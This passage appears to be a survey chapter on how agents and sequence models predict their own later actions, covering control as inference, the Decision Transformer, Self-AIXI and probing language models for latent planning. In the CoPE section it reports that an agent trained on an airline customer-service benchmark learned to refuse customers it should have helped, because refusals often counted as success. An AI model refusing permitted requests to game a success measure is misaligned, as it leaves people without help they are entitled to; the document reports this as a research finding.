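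Researchers call this control as inference. It starts with a probability distribution over sequences of actions, such as random play or a record of past behaviour, conditions that distribution on success, and reads off the next action. If π is the original policy, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q^{\pi}(s,a)}{V^{\pi}(s)}$$

Here *Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*,*a*) is the chance of success if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows π afterwards, and *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) is the average chance of success in *s* under π. Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that the new policy never succeeds less often than the old one, but the improvement can be tiny. Suppose one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the agent initially chooses each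 half the time. After conditioning on success, it chooses the better option 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap in success rate between the original policy and the best one.

Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) handles rewards of any size by giving each step an imaginary "optimality" event with probability *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is the step's reward, adjusted to be zero or less. Conditioning on all these events multiplies the probability of each course of action by *e* to the power of its total reward. If the agent's initial policy is random and the environment is deterministic, the course with the highest total reward becomes the most probable. In an environment with chance events, the method is too optimistic, because conditioning on success also makes lucky outcomes more probable. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's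 probabilities fixed and inferring only the policy.

### The Decision Transformer and luck

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to large sequence models in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recorded episodes. Each step of an episode consists of the return-to-go (the total reward still to come in that episode), the situation and the action, and the network learns to predict the action. To make the network act, the user enters a high return-to-go, and the network predicts the action that would accompany it. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the return-to-go, and the network predicts the next action. The network never compares the values of different actions or searches ahead.

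The Decision Transformer could find the shortest routes through a small network of points after training only on random walks. The environment was deterministic, so only a shortest route could earn the highest possible return, and conditioning on that return ruled out unnecessary steps. On simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is an expert's score, the model averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for a leading method that learns values and 46.4 for plain imitation.

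Conditioning on a high return works badly when high returns come from luck. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action yields 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while another always yields 10. Only the first action can yield 100, so a model conditioned on a return of 100 always takes it, and gets 1 on average. More data wouldn't help, since the model correctly predicts which action precedes a return of 100. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that conditioning on returns requires stronger assumptions to find the best policy than methods based on the Bellman equation do, including that the environment is nearly deterministic.

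Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that an agent can reliably achieve the result it is conditioned on only if that result reveals nothing extra about the outcomes of chance events in the environment. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes by how the agent behaved and conditions on each group's average return. On the puzzle game 2048, with scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.57.

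Russo attributes the problem to how success is defined. Conditioning on a return of 100 makes that return more likely, but it can lower the average. To raise the average, one can instead label each episode a success with a probability proportional to its return, then condition on success. In Yang and colleagues' example, a return of 100 would always count as a success, and a return of 10 would count one time in ten. An agent that initially chose evenly between the two options would then take the sure 10 ten times in eleven, and its average return would rise from 5.5 to about 9.2.

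### Taking a guess as evidence

Sequence models can also draw false conclusions from their own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call these auto-suggestive delusions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate them with a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. She buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always makes a profit. A model is trained on her trades and profits, but not on what she knew. It correctly predicts that she will buy half the time, and that she will make a profit whether she buys or sells.

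When the model trades in her place, it buys or sells at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will profit, although it will do so only half the time. Her decision to buy was evidence that the stock would rise, because she knew that it would. The model treats its own decision to buy as the same evidence, even though that decision is a guess.

The remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions. Let *z* be the hidden fact (whether the stock will rise), *a* the action and *o* the outcome. Someone watching the trader should predict the outcome with the formula on the left, and a model choosing for itself should use the one on the right:

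$$P(o\mid a)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid a)\,P(o\mid a,z)\qquad\qquad P(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_{z}P(z)\,P(o\mid a,z)$$

The notation do(*a*) marks an action that the agent chose without knowing *z*. The action leaves the agent's beliefs about *z* unchanged, so the model assigns a probability of one half to a profit. The model can still learn about *z* from what happens next.

Ortega and colleagues also tried both approaches on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A model imitates an expert who picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, but it starts with a probability of 1/5 that any given arm is best. Suppose it picks arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pick as the expert's, its probability that arm 3 is best rises to 1/3, despite the loss. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the probability falls to 1/13. Ortega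 and colleagues show three runs of twenty picks for each approach. The model ended up picking mostly the best arm in all three runs with interventions, but in only one of the three runs without them. A model that treats its actions as interventions is in effect using Thompson sampling.

Language models have the same problem when their own output becomes part of their input. If a model is uncertain who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell", it may continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author. The effect is small when the rest of the text already makes the hidden facts clear.

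A model can't learn the right-hand formula from recordings alone, because they don't show what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what she would have done at each point. Douglas and colleagues found that retraining a model on its own attempts also works, without an expert. Their model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by imitating experts who knew the code, part of which changed from game to game. At first it predicted that its own guesses would open the padlock, as the experts' moves always had. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with the failures marked, and its predictions began to allow for wrong guesses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predictions and the true chances, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more, fell from 1.39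 to 0.18. The model opened the padlock about as often as before, 17.1% of the time compared with 16.3%.

### Expecting to blunder later

A sequence model can also be wrong about its own later actions. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a three-cards game. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the other cards are, and every other sequence loses.

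Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. A player who starts with a diamond has a 1/4 chance of choosing two more and winning, while a player who starts with a heart has a 1/2 chance of winning. Among winning games, hearts are twice as common as diamonds in the first round, so a model conditioned on winning starts with a heart two-thirds of the time.

Yet this model would never make the random players' later mistakes. Every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with two more, so after a first diamond the conditioned model would always choose two more and win. It avoids the first diamond because its first choice reflects how random players would finish the game. Even a perfect model of the random players would choose the same way, so the cause isn't inaccurate prediction. Rollout also forecasts weaker play than the agent will produce.

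The model can correct this by learning from its own games. After it has played many, one conditions on winning again and retrains it. Dividing Bayes' rule for the diamond by Bayes' rule for the heart gives the new odds of starting with a diamond:

$$\frac{\pi^{+}(\diamondsuit)}{\pi^{+}(\heartsuit)}=\frac{\pi(\diamondsuit)}{\pi(\heartsuit)}\times\frac{Q^{\pi}(\diamondsuit)}{Q^{\pi}(\heartsuit)}$$

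For random players, the odds of a diamond to a heart are 1:1. They win 1/4 of the time after a diamond and 1/2 of the time after a heart, so conditioning on winning changes the odds to 1:2. From then on, the model always wins after a diamond and still wins half the time after a heart, so each further round doubles the odds of a diamond.

| Player | Chance of winning after a diamond | Odds of starting with a diamond | Games won |
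|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/4 | 1:1 | 37.5% |
| Conditioned on winning | 1 | 1:2 | 66.7% |
| Retrained once | 1 | 1:1 | 75% |
| Retrained twice | 1 | 2:1 | 83.3% |
| Retrained three times | 1 | 4:1 | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy if the original policy gives every action some chance. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, extend this to a broad class of problems, including some with discounting. Retraining converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took, so it can't add an action that never appears in the data. Convergence can also be slow. With the two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, an agent that starts by choosing evenly needs about 230 rounds before it picks the better one 99% of the time.

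Douglas and colleagues tested retraining using noughts and crosses. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games and conditioned it on winning. Against an opponent who moved at random, with a draw counting as half a win, the network averaged 0.71 when it went first. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it averaged 0.83. According to the theory, the gap between its play with and without conditioning on a win should eventually close, but it hardly changed.

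Much of reinforcement learning already includes this repair. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes successful actions more likely, updates the policy after each new batch of the policy's own attempts. Russo shows that each update moves the policy in the same direction as one small step of retraining on successes. An agent trained this way keeps getting new data about how it will play later. Self-AIXI also learns about its own policy as it acts.

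### Measuring incoherence

Karwowski and Douglas compare a policy with the choices that its own later play would justify. Let *Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*,*a*) again be the chance of success after action *a* if the policy π continues. The comparison policy chooses actions in proportion to a power of this chance:

$$\pi^{\delta}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;Q^{\pi}(s,a)^{1/\delta}$$

The temperature δ sets how strongly the comparison policy favours the best action, with lower temperatures favouring it more. The incoherence of π is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the situations that π reaches and added up over time:

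$$\kappa_{\delta}(\pi)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi^{\delta}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

In the three-cards game with δ = 1, the conditioned model wins every time after a diamond and half the time after a heart, so the comparison policy starts with a diamond at odds of 2:1. The model's own odds are 1:2, which gives an incoherence of (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23. The model's later choices already match the comparison policy's, so they add nothing to the incoherence.

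After two rounds of retraining, the odds are 2:1 and the incoherence at δ = 1 is zero, but the model still loses one game in six. A coherent policy therefore need not be optimal. It chooses in line with its own prospects, but at a high temperature it still often chooses the worse option. The policy that always starts with a diamond becomes coherent only as δ approaches zero.

Karwowski and Douglas computed incoherence in 140 small, randomly generated decision problems. It tended to be higher where the action that is best if later actions are random differed from the optimal action (a correlation of 0.40), which is also where the effective horizon tends to be long. Over four rounds of conditioning, policies earned more as they became more coherent, and the correlation within each problem averaged 0.98. These problems had at most 122 situations, so the figures may not carry over to large models.

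### Three equivalent repairs

Karwowski and Douglas also show that retraining is equivalent to two other ways of removing incoherence. One changes the reward after each round by adding the logarithm of each action's new probability to that action's original reward. Actions the agent is now likely to take become more rewarding, so the agent takes its improved later choices into account when it evaluates an earlier step. This gives the same sequence of policies as retraining, whether or not the environment has chance events.

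The other lowers the temperature by raising the success probability of each course of action to the power *n*, which amounts to requiring the same moves to win *n* times in a row. In the three-cards game, a random player who starts with a diamond has a 1/4 chance of choosing two more, and those moves then win every time. One who starts with a heart wins *n* times in a row with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. The odds of starting with a diamond are therefore 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 4, or 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1 for *n* from 1 to 4, the same as with retraining.

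Lowering the temperature matches retraining only if the environment is deterministic. Suppose one action always gives a 60% chance of success, while another is equally likely to lead to a situation where success is certain or one where it is impossible. Retraining increasingly favours the first action, because its overall chance of success is 60% rather than 50%. But if the agent has to succeed twice from the situation it reaches, its chance is 36% after the first action and still 50% after the second. Lowering the temperature then favours the second action, although it is worse, because it sometimes leads to the situation where success is certain.

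In deterministic settings such as writing text, a developer can therefore choose when to use the computing time that the improvement requires. Retraining uses it once, in advance. Generating several answers and keeping the best has a similar effect to lowering the temperature, but takes extra computing time on every question.

### Training an agent to forecast its next actions

The three repairs don't require the agent to state any forecast of its later actions. CoPE, a training method that Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, published in October 2026, does. It builds on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. CoPE adds a second objective, based only on the successful attempts:

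$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}\Big[\sum_t \log p_{\theta}(a_t,\dots,a_{t+K}\mid h_t)\Big]$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is everything the agent has seen and done up to step *t*, and training minimises the total. With *K* = 2, the model predicts the action it took at step *t* and the next two, without seeing the observations in between. The weight λ is 0.01. The same network acts and forecasts, and an added instruction prompts it to forecast. After training, the agent gets no such instruction and still acts one step at a time, so forecasting can affect its behaviour only through what the network learned.

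Yu and colleagues tested CoPE on five benchmarks, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for AppWorld and a 7-billion-parameter one for the other four. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GRPO | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Simulated household tasks | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 64.5 | 77.0 |
| ScienceWorld | Elementary science experiments | 64.5 | 72.5 |
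| τ²-bench | Customer service | 27.5 | 28.7 |
| AppWorld, normal | Using several apps through code | 41.7 | 55.4 |
| AppWorld, challenge | Harder tasks of the same kind | 18.7 | 22.5 |

The small overall gain on τ²-bench combines a rise in retail success, from 17.5% to 29.4%, with a fall in airline success, from 26.2% to 16.2%. In 38% of the airline tasks, the right response is to leave the booking database unchanged, which an agent can do by refusing the customer's request. Early in training, the agent succeeded at 52% of these tasks but only 8.9% of those that required a change. Most of its successful attempts were therefore refusals, and it learned to refuse customers it should have helped. As with the Decision Transformer, success depended partly on something the agent didn't control, which here was the task it was given.

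On ScienceWorld, simply adding imitation of successful attempts to GRPO lowered the success rate from 64.5% to 57.0%. Having the model predict only its current action raised the rate to 66.5%, and having it also predict the next two raised it to 72.5%. Predicting the next four instead of the next two worked slightly less well, probably because actions that far ahead depend on observations the model hasn't seen yet.

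Because the model learns these forecasts only from successful attempts, they describe what the agent does when things go well. A planner that treated them as predictions of the agent's average behaviour would be overconfident.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the acting policy had already learned the information in the forecasts, by using a separately trained forecaster to help choose among eight candidate actions at each step. This raised the GRPO agent's success rate on ScienceWorld from 69% to 72%, but left the CoPE agent's almost unchanged, at 73% compared with 73.5%. The CoPE agent apparently already had the useful information. However, it could have learned better habits for each situation without representing its later actions when choosing the current one.

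## An ideal agent that predicts its own actions instead of searching

An agent trained with CoPE learns to predict its next few actions but doesn't use the prediction when it acts. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent, instead chooses each action by predicting its own later behaviour. Its designers wanted to know whether such an agent could do as well as AIXI, which searches over all its later actions.

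Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of intelligent behaviour in an unknown environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe. An environment whose shortest program is *K* bits long gets a starting weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then compares every possible plan for responding to what it might observe, and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI thus assumes that it will act optimally at every later step. No computer can run it, but theorists use it as a standard for other agents.

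### Learning a forecast of oneself

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined Self-AIXI. It learns about its environment as AIXI does, and it learns about itself in the same way. It starts with a weighted list of policies that it might be following. After each of its own actions, it raises the weights of the policies that made that action likely. The weighted mixture of these policies, ζ, is its forecast of its own behaviour. After a history *h*, it takes the action

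$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where ξ is its weighted mixture of environments, and *Q* is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and ζ chooses every later action.

This is rollout with a base policy that the agent learns from its own history. Each choice becomes part of that history, and ζ learns to predict it, much as MuZero's network learns to predict the results of its searches.

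Catt and colleagues also tested two programs that a real computer can run. Both learned a model of their environment and ran 500 simulations before each move. One assumed random play in the later part of each simulation, while the other used a learned prediction of its own actions. Each program ran once on each of five small tasks, for 10,000 steps per task. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

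| Task | Assumes random play | Predicts its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction clearly helped on the first three tasks and made no real difference on the other two. Both programs still searched, so the test shows that self-prediction can improve a search, but not whether it can replace one.

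### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

Catt and colleagues proved that, on average, the value of Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches the best value attainable in ξ, which AIXI achieves by definition. As Self-AIXI acts, ζ comes to predict its actions accurately, so the gain from choosing the best next action instead of following ζ shrinks towards zero. A policy is optimal if no change to a single action would improve it in any situation.

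But ζ becomes accurate only in situations the agent reaches. Suppose the student with the essay gives herself a 0.4 probability of revising if she takes an extension, so she always hands it in on Friday. She never finds out that she would revise on Saturday, and her forecast that she will hand the essay in on Friday is always right.

To exclude such cases, Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Let Δ be the gap between the best possible value and the value the agent forecasts for itself. The assumption is that the expected gap after any available action is at most 1 + α times the expected gap after the agent's usual actions, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the gap after an action the agent avoids can be at most about 11% larger. If choosing the best next action gains less than β over following ζ, then

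$$\Delta\;<\;\beta+\gamma(1+\alpha)\Delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta\;<\;\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

and Δ shrinks to zero along with β. The student violates the assumption. After she takes an extension, the gap is 80 − 68 = 12 marks, and after she hands the essay in, it is zero.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objected that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". Wyeth's example is an agent that wants to reach another island and could easily swim there, but could also choose to drown once it is in the water. If it doubts that it would swim, it may never jump in and find out. Under the assumption, the agent in effect already knows that it would swim. Wyeth offered a replacement theorem that requires only that the agent be confident it will keep choosing by the same rule. Wyeth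 later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can still undervalue actions it doesn't take.

The convergence theorem also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be on its list of policies. This is hard to arrange, because adding a policy to the list changes ζ, which changes what Self-AIXI does. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs a list that includes Self-AIXI's policy. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle.

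### How a pessimistic forecast can last

In November 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* settled the question with a counterexample in which Self-AIXI never comes to act like AIXI. The agent can move up or down, and getting the best reward requires more consecutive down moves than it plans ahead.

Suppose each up move earns 0.85 points. The first down move in a run earns nothing, and each further one earns 1. With γ = 0.9, always going up is worth 8.5 points and always going down is worth 9, so AIXI goes down. Self-AIXI predicts that after one down move it would go back to up for good, so it values the down move at only 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65. It therefore goes up at this and every later step.

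The agent expects to go up because nearly all its starting weight is on policies that always go up. A down move would rule these out, and the forecast would then depend on the remaining policies. Their weights are set by the length of their programs, which depends on the programming language. The paper constructs a language in which each remaining policy has a "reverting" version with a much shorter program. This version copies the original until it has made the run of down moves that the agent can plan, and then always goes up. If its program is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight, so the agent would still expect to go up after a down move.

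The agent predicts the rewards almost perfectly, so it isn't mistaken about the world. Its list also includes its own policy, and each up move confirms its forecast. Planning more steps ahead doesn't remove the problem, because for any fixed number of steps, some environment requires a longer run.

Rollout's guarantee still holds, since the agent gets the 8.5 points it forecast. Repeated rollout can do better because each round recalculates the forecast for every situation, including those the current policy avoids, while Self-AIXI's forecast improves only for situations the agent encounters.

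The programming language in the counterexample is contrived, but an ordinary 0.4 probability of revising is enough for the student to get stuck. An agent that learns about itself only from what it does can easily stay pessimistic about how it would act in situations it hasn't faced.

AIXI avoids this trap by assuming that it controls all its later actions, but that assumption can be false. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn to stay out. Wyeth suggests that the trade-off is inherent, since an agent built to trust its own plans can't take this kind of interference into account.

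AIXI can also get stuck because of its beliefs about the world. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that suitable starting weights can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose rewards stay above some positive minimum. In one example, AIXI earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, but it gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. So even a Self-AIXI that matched AIXI wouldn't necessarily do well.

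### Escaping through random moves

In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026), Kim and Lee repair Self-AIXI by making it explore. It picks a random action with a small probability τ and otherwise chooses as before. In the example above, it will sometimes go down at random. It then chooses to go down again, because a second down move immediately earns 1 point. It gradually learns to predict that it will follow one down move with more, until going down from the start looks better than going up.

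Kim and Lee prove that the agent's shortfall from the best possible value eventually stays below a limit that depends on τ, without assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy. If there are *A* actions, the agent takes any given sequence of *L* actions with probability at least (τ/*A*)<sup>*L*</sup>, so it can't stay badly wrong about what it would do after that sequence. The result holds in every environment on the agent's list. AIXI has no guarantee this strong. For any limit below a quarter of the maximum value, there are environments in which the shortfall of AIXI, or of any other agent that never acts at random, doesn't stay below that limit.

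The agent's own policy still has to be on its list. The random moves also never stop, and in Kim and Lee's proof they can increase the shortfall by as much as 2τ/(1 − γ) of the maximum value. In the example, going up forever loses 0.5 points out of a maximum of 10, or 5%. To guarantee a loss below 5%, τ has to be below 0.0025.

With so few random moves, escape can take a very long time, and the theorem sets no limit on how long. At τ = 0.0025, the agent moves down by accident about once in 800 steps. If only the fifth down move in a row gave any reward, the agent would first have to make four accidental down moves in a row, which would happen about once in 400 billion steps.

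It also doesn't make exploration safe. It compares the agent with the best the agent could still do from its current situation, so if a random move destroys the agent, the shortfall is zero because the agent can do no better. With two actions and τ = 0.0025, an agent that spends 1,000 steps beside a cliff has a 71% chance of stepping off at random. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that exploration is fundamentally dangerous, and that an agent which explores enough to become optimal in every environment is doomed.

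Kim and Lee's main result concerns AIQI, an agent with a much coarser self-model. For each available action, AIQI predicts only the total reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps, without modelling its environment or forecasting its later actions. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction. If it sometimes acts at random and its list of possible predictors includes the correct one, its shortfall also eventually stays below a chosen limit. This result requires AIQI to learn from its own behaviour. If it learned from another agent's record, it would value each action as if that agent would choose the later ones, which is the mistake behind predictor-policy incoherence.

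### When an agent's own action is evidence about others

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so its actions give it evidence only about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies embedded Bayesian agents, which keep a single list of possible universes. Each universe includes both the agent's policy and its environment, so the agent's actions can change its beliefs about the world, including other agents.

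Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. It and another agent each cooperate 90% of the time in the first universe and 10% of the time in the second. Within each universe, the two choose independently. Before it acts, the agent thinks the other agent is 50% likely to cooperate. If it cooperates, the first universe becomes 90% likely, and the probability that the other agent cooperates rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.18. If the agent had separate beliefs about its own actions and the other agent's, the probability would have stayed at 50% in both cases.

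This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| What the agent believes about the other player | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| It is 50% likely to cooperate, whatever the agent does | 1.5 | 3 |
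| It is 82% likely to make the same choice | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| It is certain to make the same choice | 3 | 1 |

If the agent learns nothing about the other player from its own choice, defecting always has the higher expected payoff. If it does learn something, cooperating is better when the probability that the two players' choices match is above five in seven. An embedded agent that knows it faces a copy of itself therefore cooperates. Followers of causal decision theory would still defect, because they judge an action only by its effects, and their choice doesn't cause the copy's.

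The model that imitated a stock trader drew a wrong conclusion by treating its own action as evidence. An agent's action can still be good evidence of what another agent will do, because two copies of a program tend to choose alike. If an embedded agent's list of possible universes includes the true one, its predictions about the actions it keeps taking become accurate. In the trader's place, it would learn that its own purchases make a profit only half the time.

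Weights that favour short descriptions already favour similarity between agents, because a universe in which two agents share a program takes fewer bits to describe than one in which their programs are unrelated. The agent therefore needs no special initial belief that others resemble it. But its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong. The paper proves that embedded agents, too, can keep moving up forever because they expect that they would abandon a run of down moves.

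## Whether trained networks represent their own later words and moves

Self-AIXI has a separate component that predicts its own actions, so an observer could read its forecast directly. Language models and game-playing networks have no such component. If they represent their later words or moves, they do so somewhere in their activations (the thousands of numbers that their layers compute to produce each output), and researchers have to find out where.

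### A test for latent planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The network must represent a later word or concept in a way that causes it to produce that word, which the paper calls forward planning. The same representation must also cause the network to produce earlier text that fits the word, which the paper calls backward planning.

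Suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If it represents "accountant" before it writes the article, and this causes it to write "an" rather than "a", it meets both conditions. A model that completes a sentence about the capital of Texas may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" before the city's name whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning only.

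Researchers look for representations of later words and moves in three main ways. Probing trains a small separate predictor to read a fact, such as a later word, from a network's activations. Activation patching replaces some of the activations with those from a run on a different input, to see whether the output changes to match. Steering adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations to push the output towards a particular result, such as a different rhyme.

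A successful probe proves little by itself, because it may pick up information that the network never uses. If a model is writing out the even numbers, a probe could predict the tenth one in advance, although counting in twos takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also give an experimental example. They had models continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1, while guessing among the four possible animals would score about 0.25.

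They then replaced all the activations at the last position of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually stayed. The lead-up was also too general to count as backward planning, since "a small, curious" fits a rabbit as well as a fox. However, the choice of animal may have depended on activations at other positions, which the experiment didn't change.

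### What researchers can read in advance

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict features of a model's whole response before the model had written any of it. These features included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps and the option the model would choose after explaining itself. The probes predicted all of these better than chance, even on datasets they had not been trained on. Within each model family, the predictions were better for larger models. For two of the features, the probes were most accurate near the start and end of the response.

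Dong and colleagues leave open whether the activations they probed influence the response. Sheng and colleagues provide causal evidence for length, since they made a model's reasoning longer or shorter by shifting its activity along a single direction.

When Dong and colleagues prompted models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were far less accurate than the probes' predictions. Estimates from base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, barely correlated with the actual lengths. A model can therefore carry information about its answer that its own estimate doesn't reflect. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on many answers of known length, while the instruction-following models were given no examples.

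Other researchers use a language model to translate activations into words. Hanna and Ameisen describe work by Pochinkov, who used one such tool, Patchscopes, to look for the topic of a paragraph that a model was about to start. Like a probe, a translation shows what someone can decode but not what the network uses.

Networks seem to carry information further ahead on some tasks than on others. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on separate tasks and compressed their activations into short codes. They measured how much a summary of the activations before the first output revealed about the network's state at each later output. In networks completing sentences in an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens.

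The result was different when the network had to find a route through a set of linked points. On short routes with two points between the start and the goal, the early activations carried more information about the second point than about the first. The second point is next to the goal, so the network may have been working backwards from the goal.

Each of these puzzles had two correct routes and a decoy, which shared no intermediate points. In short puzzles that the network solved, the early activations carried six to eight times as much information about the correct route it didn't write as about the decoy. In longer puzzles, they carried about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. All three routes were in the prompt, so the difference suggests that the network had partly worked out both solutions before it started writing. But the study didn't change any activations, so it doesn't show that the network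 used this information.

### Information that is useful later by accident

A network's activations may help it predict later words even if it didn't compute them for that purpose. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possibilities. Under "pre-caching", the network computes something that doesn't help with the next word in order to help with a later one. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever is most useful for the next word also happens to be most useful for later words.

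Wu and colleagues built an artificial task that a network can solve only by pre-caching, and a transformer learned to solve it. They also trained language models with a "myopic" method that trains each position's computation only to predict the next word. The results suggested that small models such as GPT-2 do little pre-caching in ordinary text, and that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

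Latent planning doesn't require pre-caching. Representing "accountant" helps a model choose "an", so training on the next word alone would reward it for computing the noun early. A network can therefore meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without computing anything that helps only with later words.

### Planned words in language models

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found the first causal evidence of latent planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount in *What's the Plan?* (2026), Lindsey's team gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's activations already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed this representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful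 habit" instead, changing both the last word and the words leading up to it.

Either word would have rhymed, so the activations represented a choice of word as well as the required sound. The researchers could also insert the representation of an unrelated word, such as "green", and get the model to use that word in place of a rhyme. But they reported only a few examples, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the model is closed.

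Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the open Qwen3 models and compared sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They split the models' activations into "features", each of which ideally responds to a single concept. In their simplest task, the models completed 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, about a quarter of which required "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

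Features for the planned noun were active before the article and affected whether the models wrote "a" or "an". Switching them off made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Making them five times as strong in cases the models had got wrong made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the noun takes "a", which the models write by default.

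Hanna and Ameisen also used a counting task, because a model might store "an accountant" as a single unit. In the task, some dogs leave and the model has to write "is" or "are" before the number that remain. A stored phrase is a less plausible explanation here, and they again found that features for the upcoming number influenced the verb. The smaller models usually got the number right but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

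The researchers also forced models to continue after the wrong verb. The smaller models still gave the correct number, but those with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to fit the verb. In the larger models, the plan and the words leading up to the number influenced each other.

Planning in one task doesn't guarantee planning in a similar one. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they rarely had features for the coming noun, and none got more than 60% of the "la" cases right.

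### Three studies of rhyme

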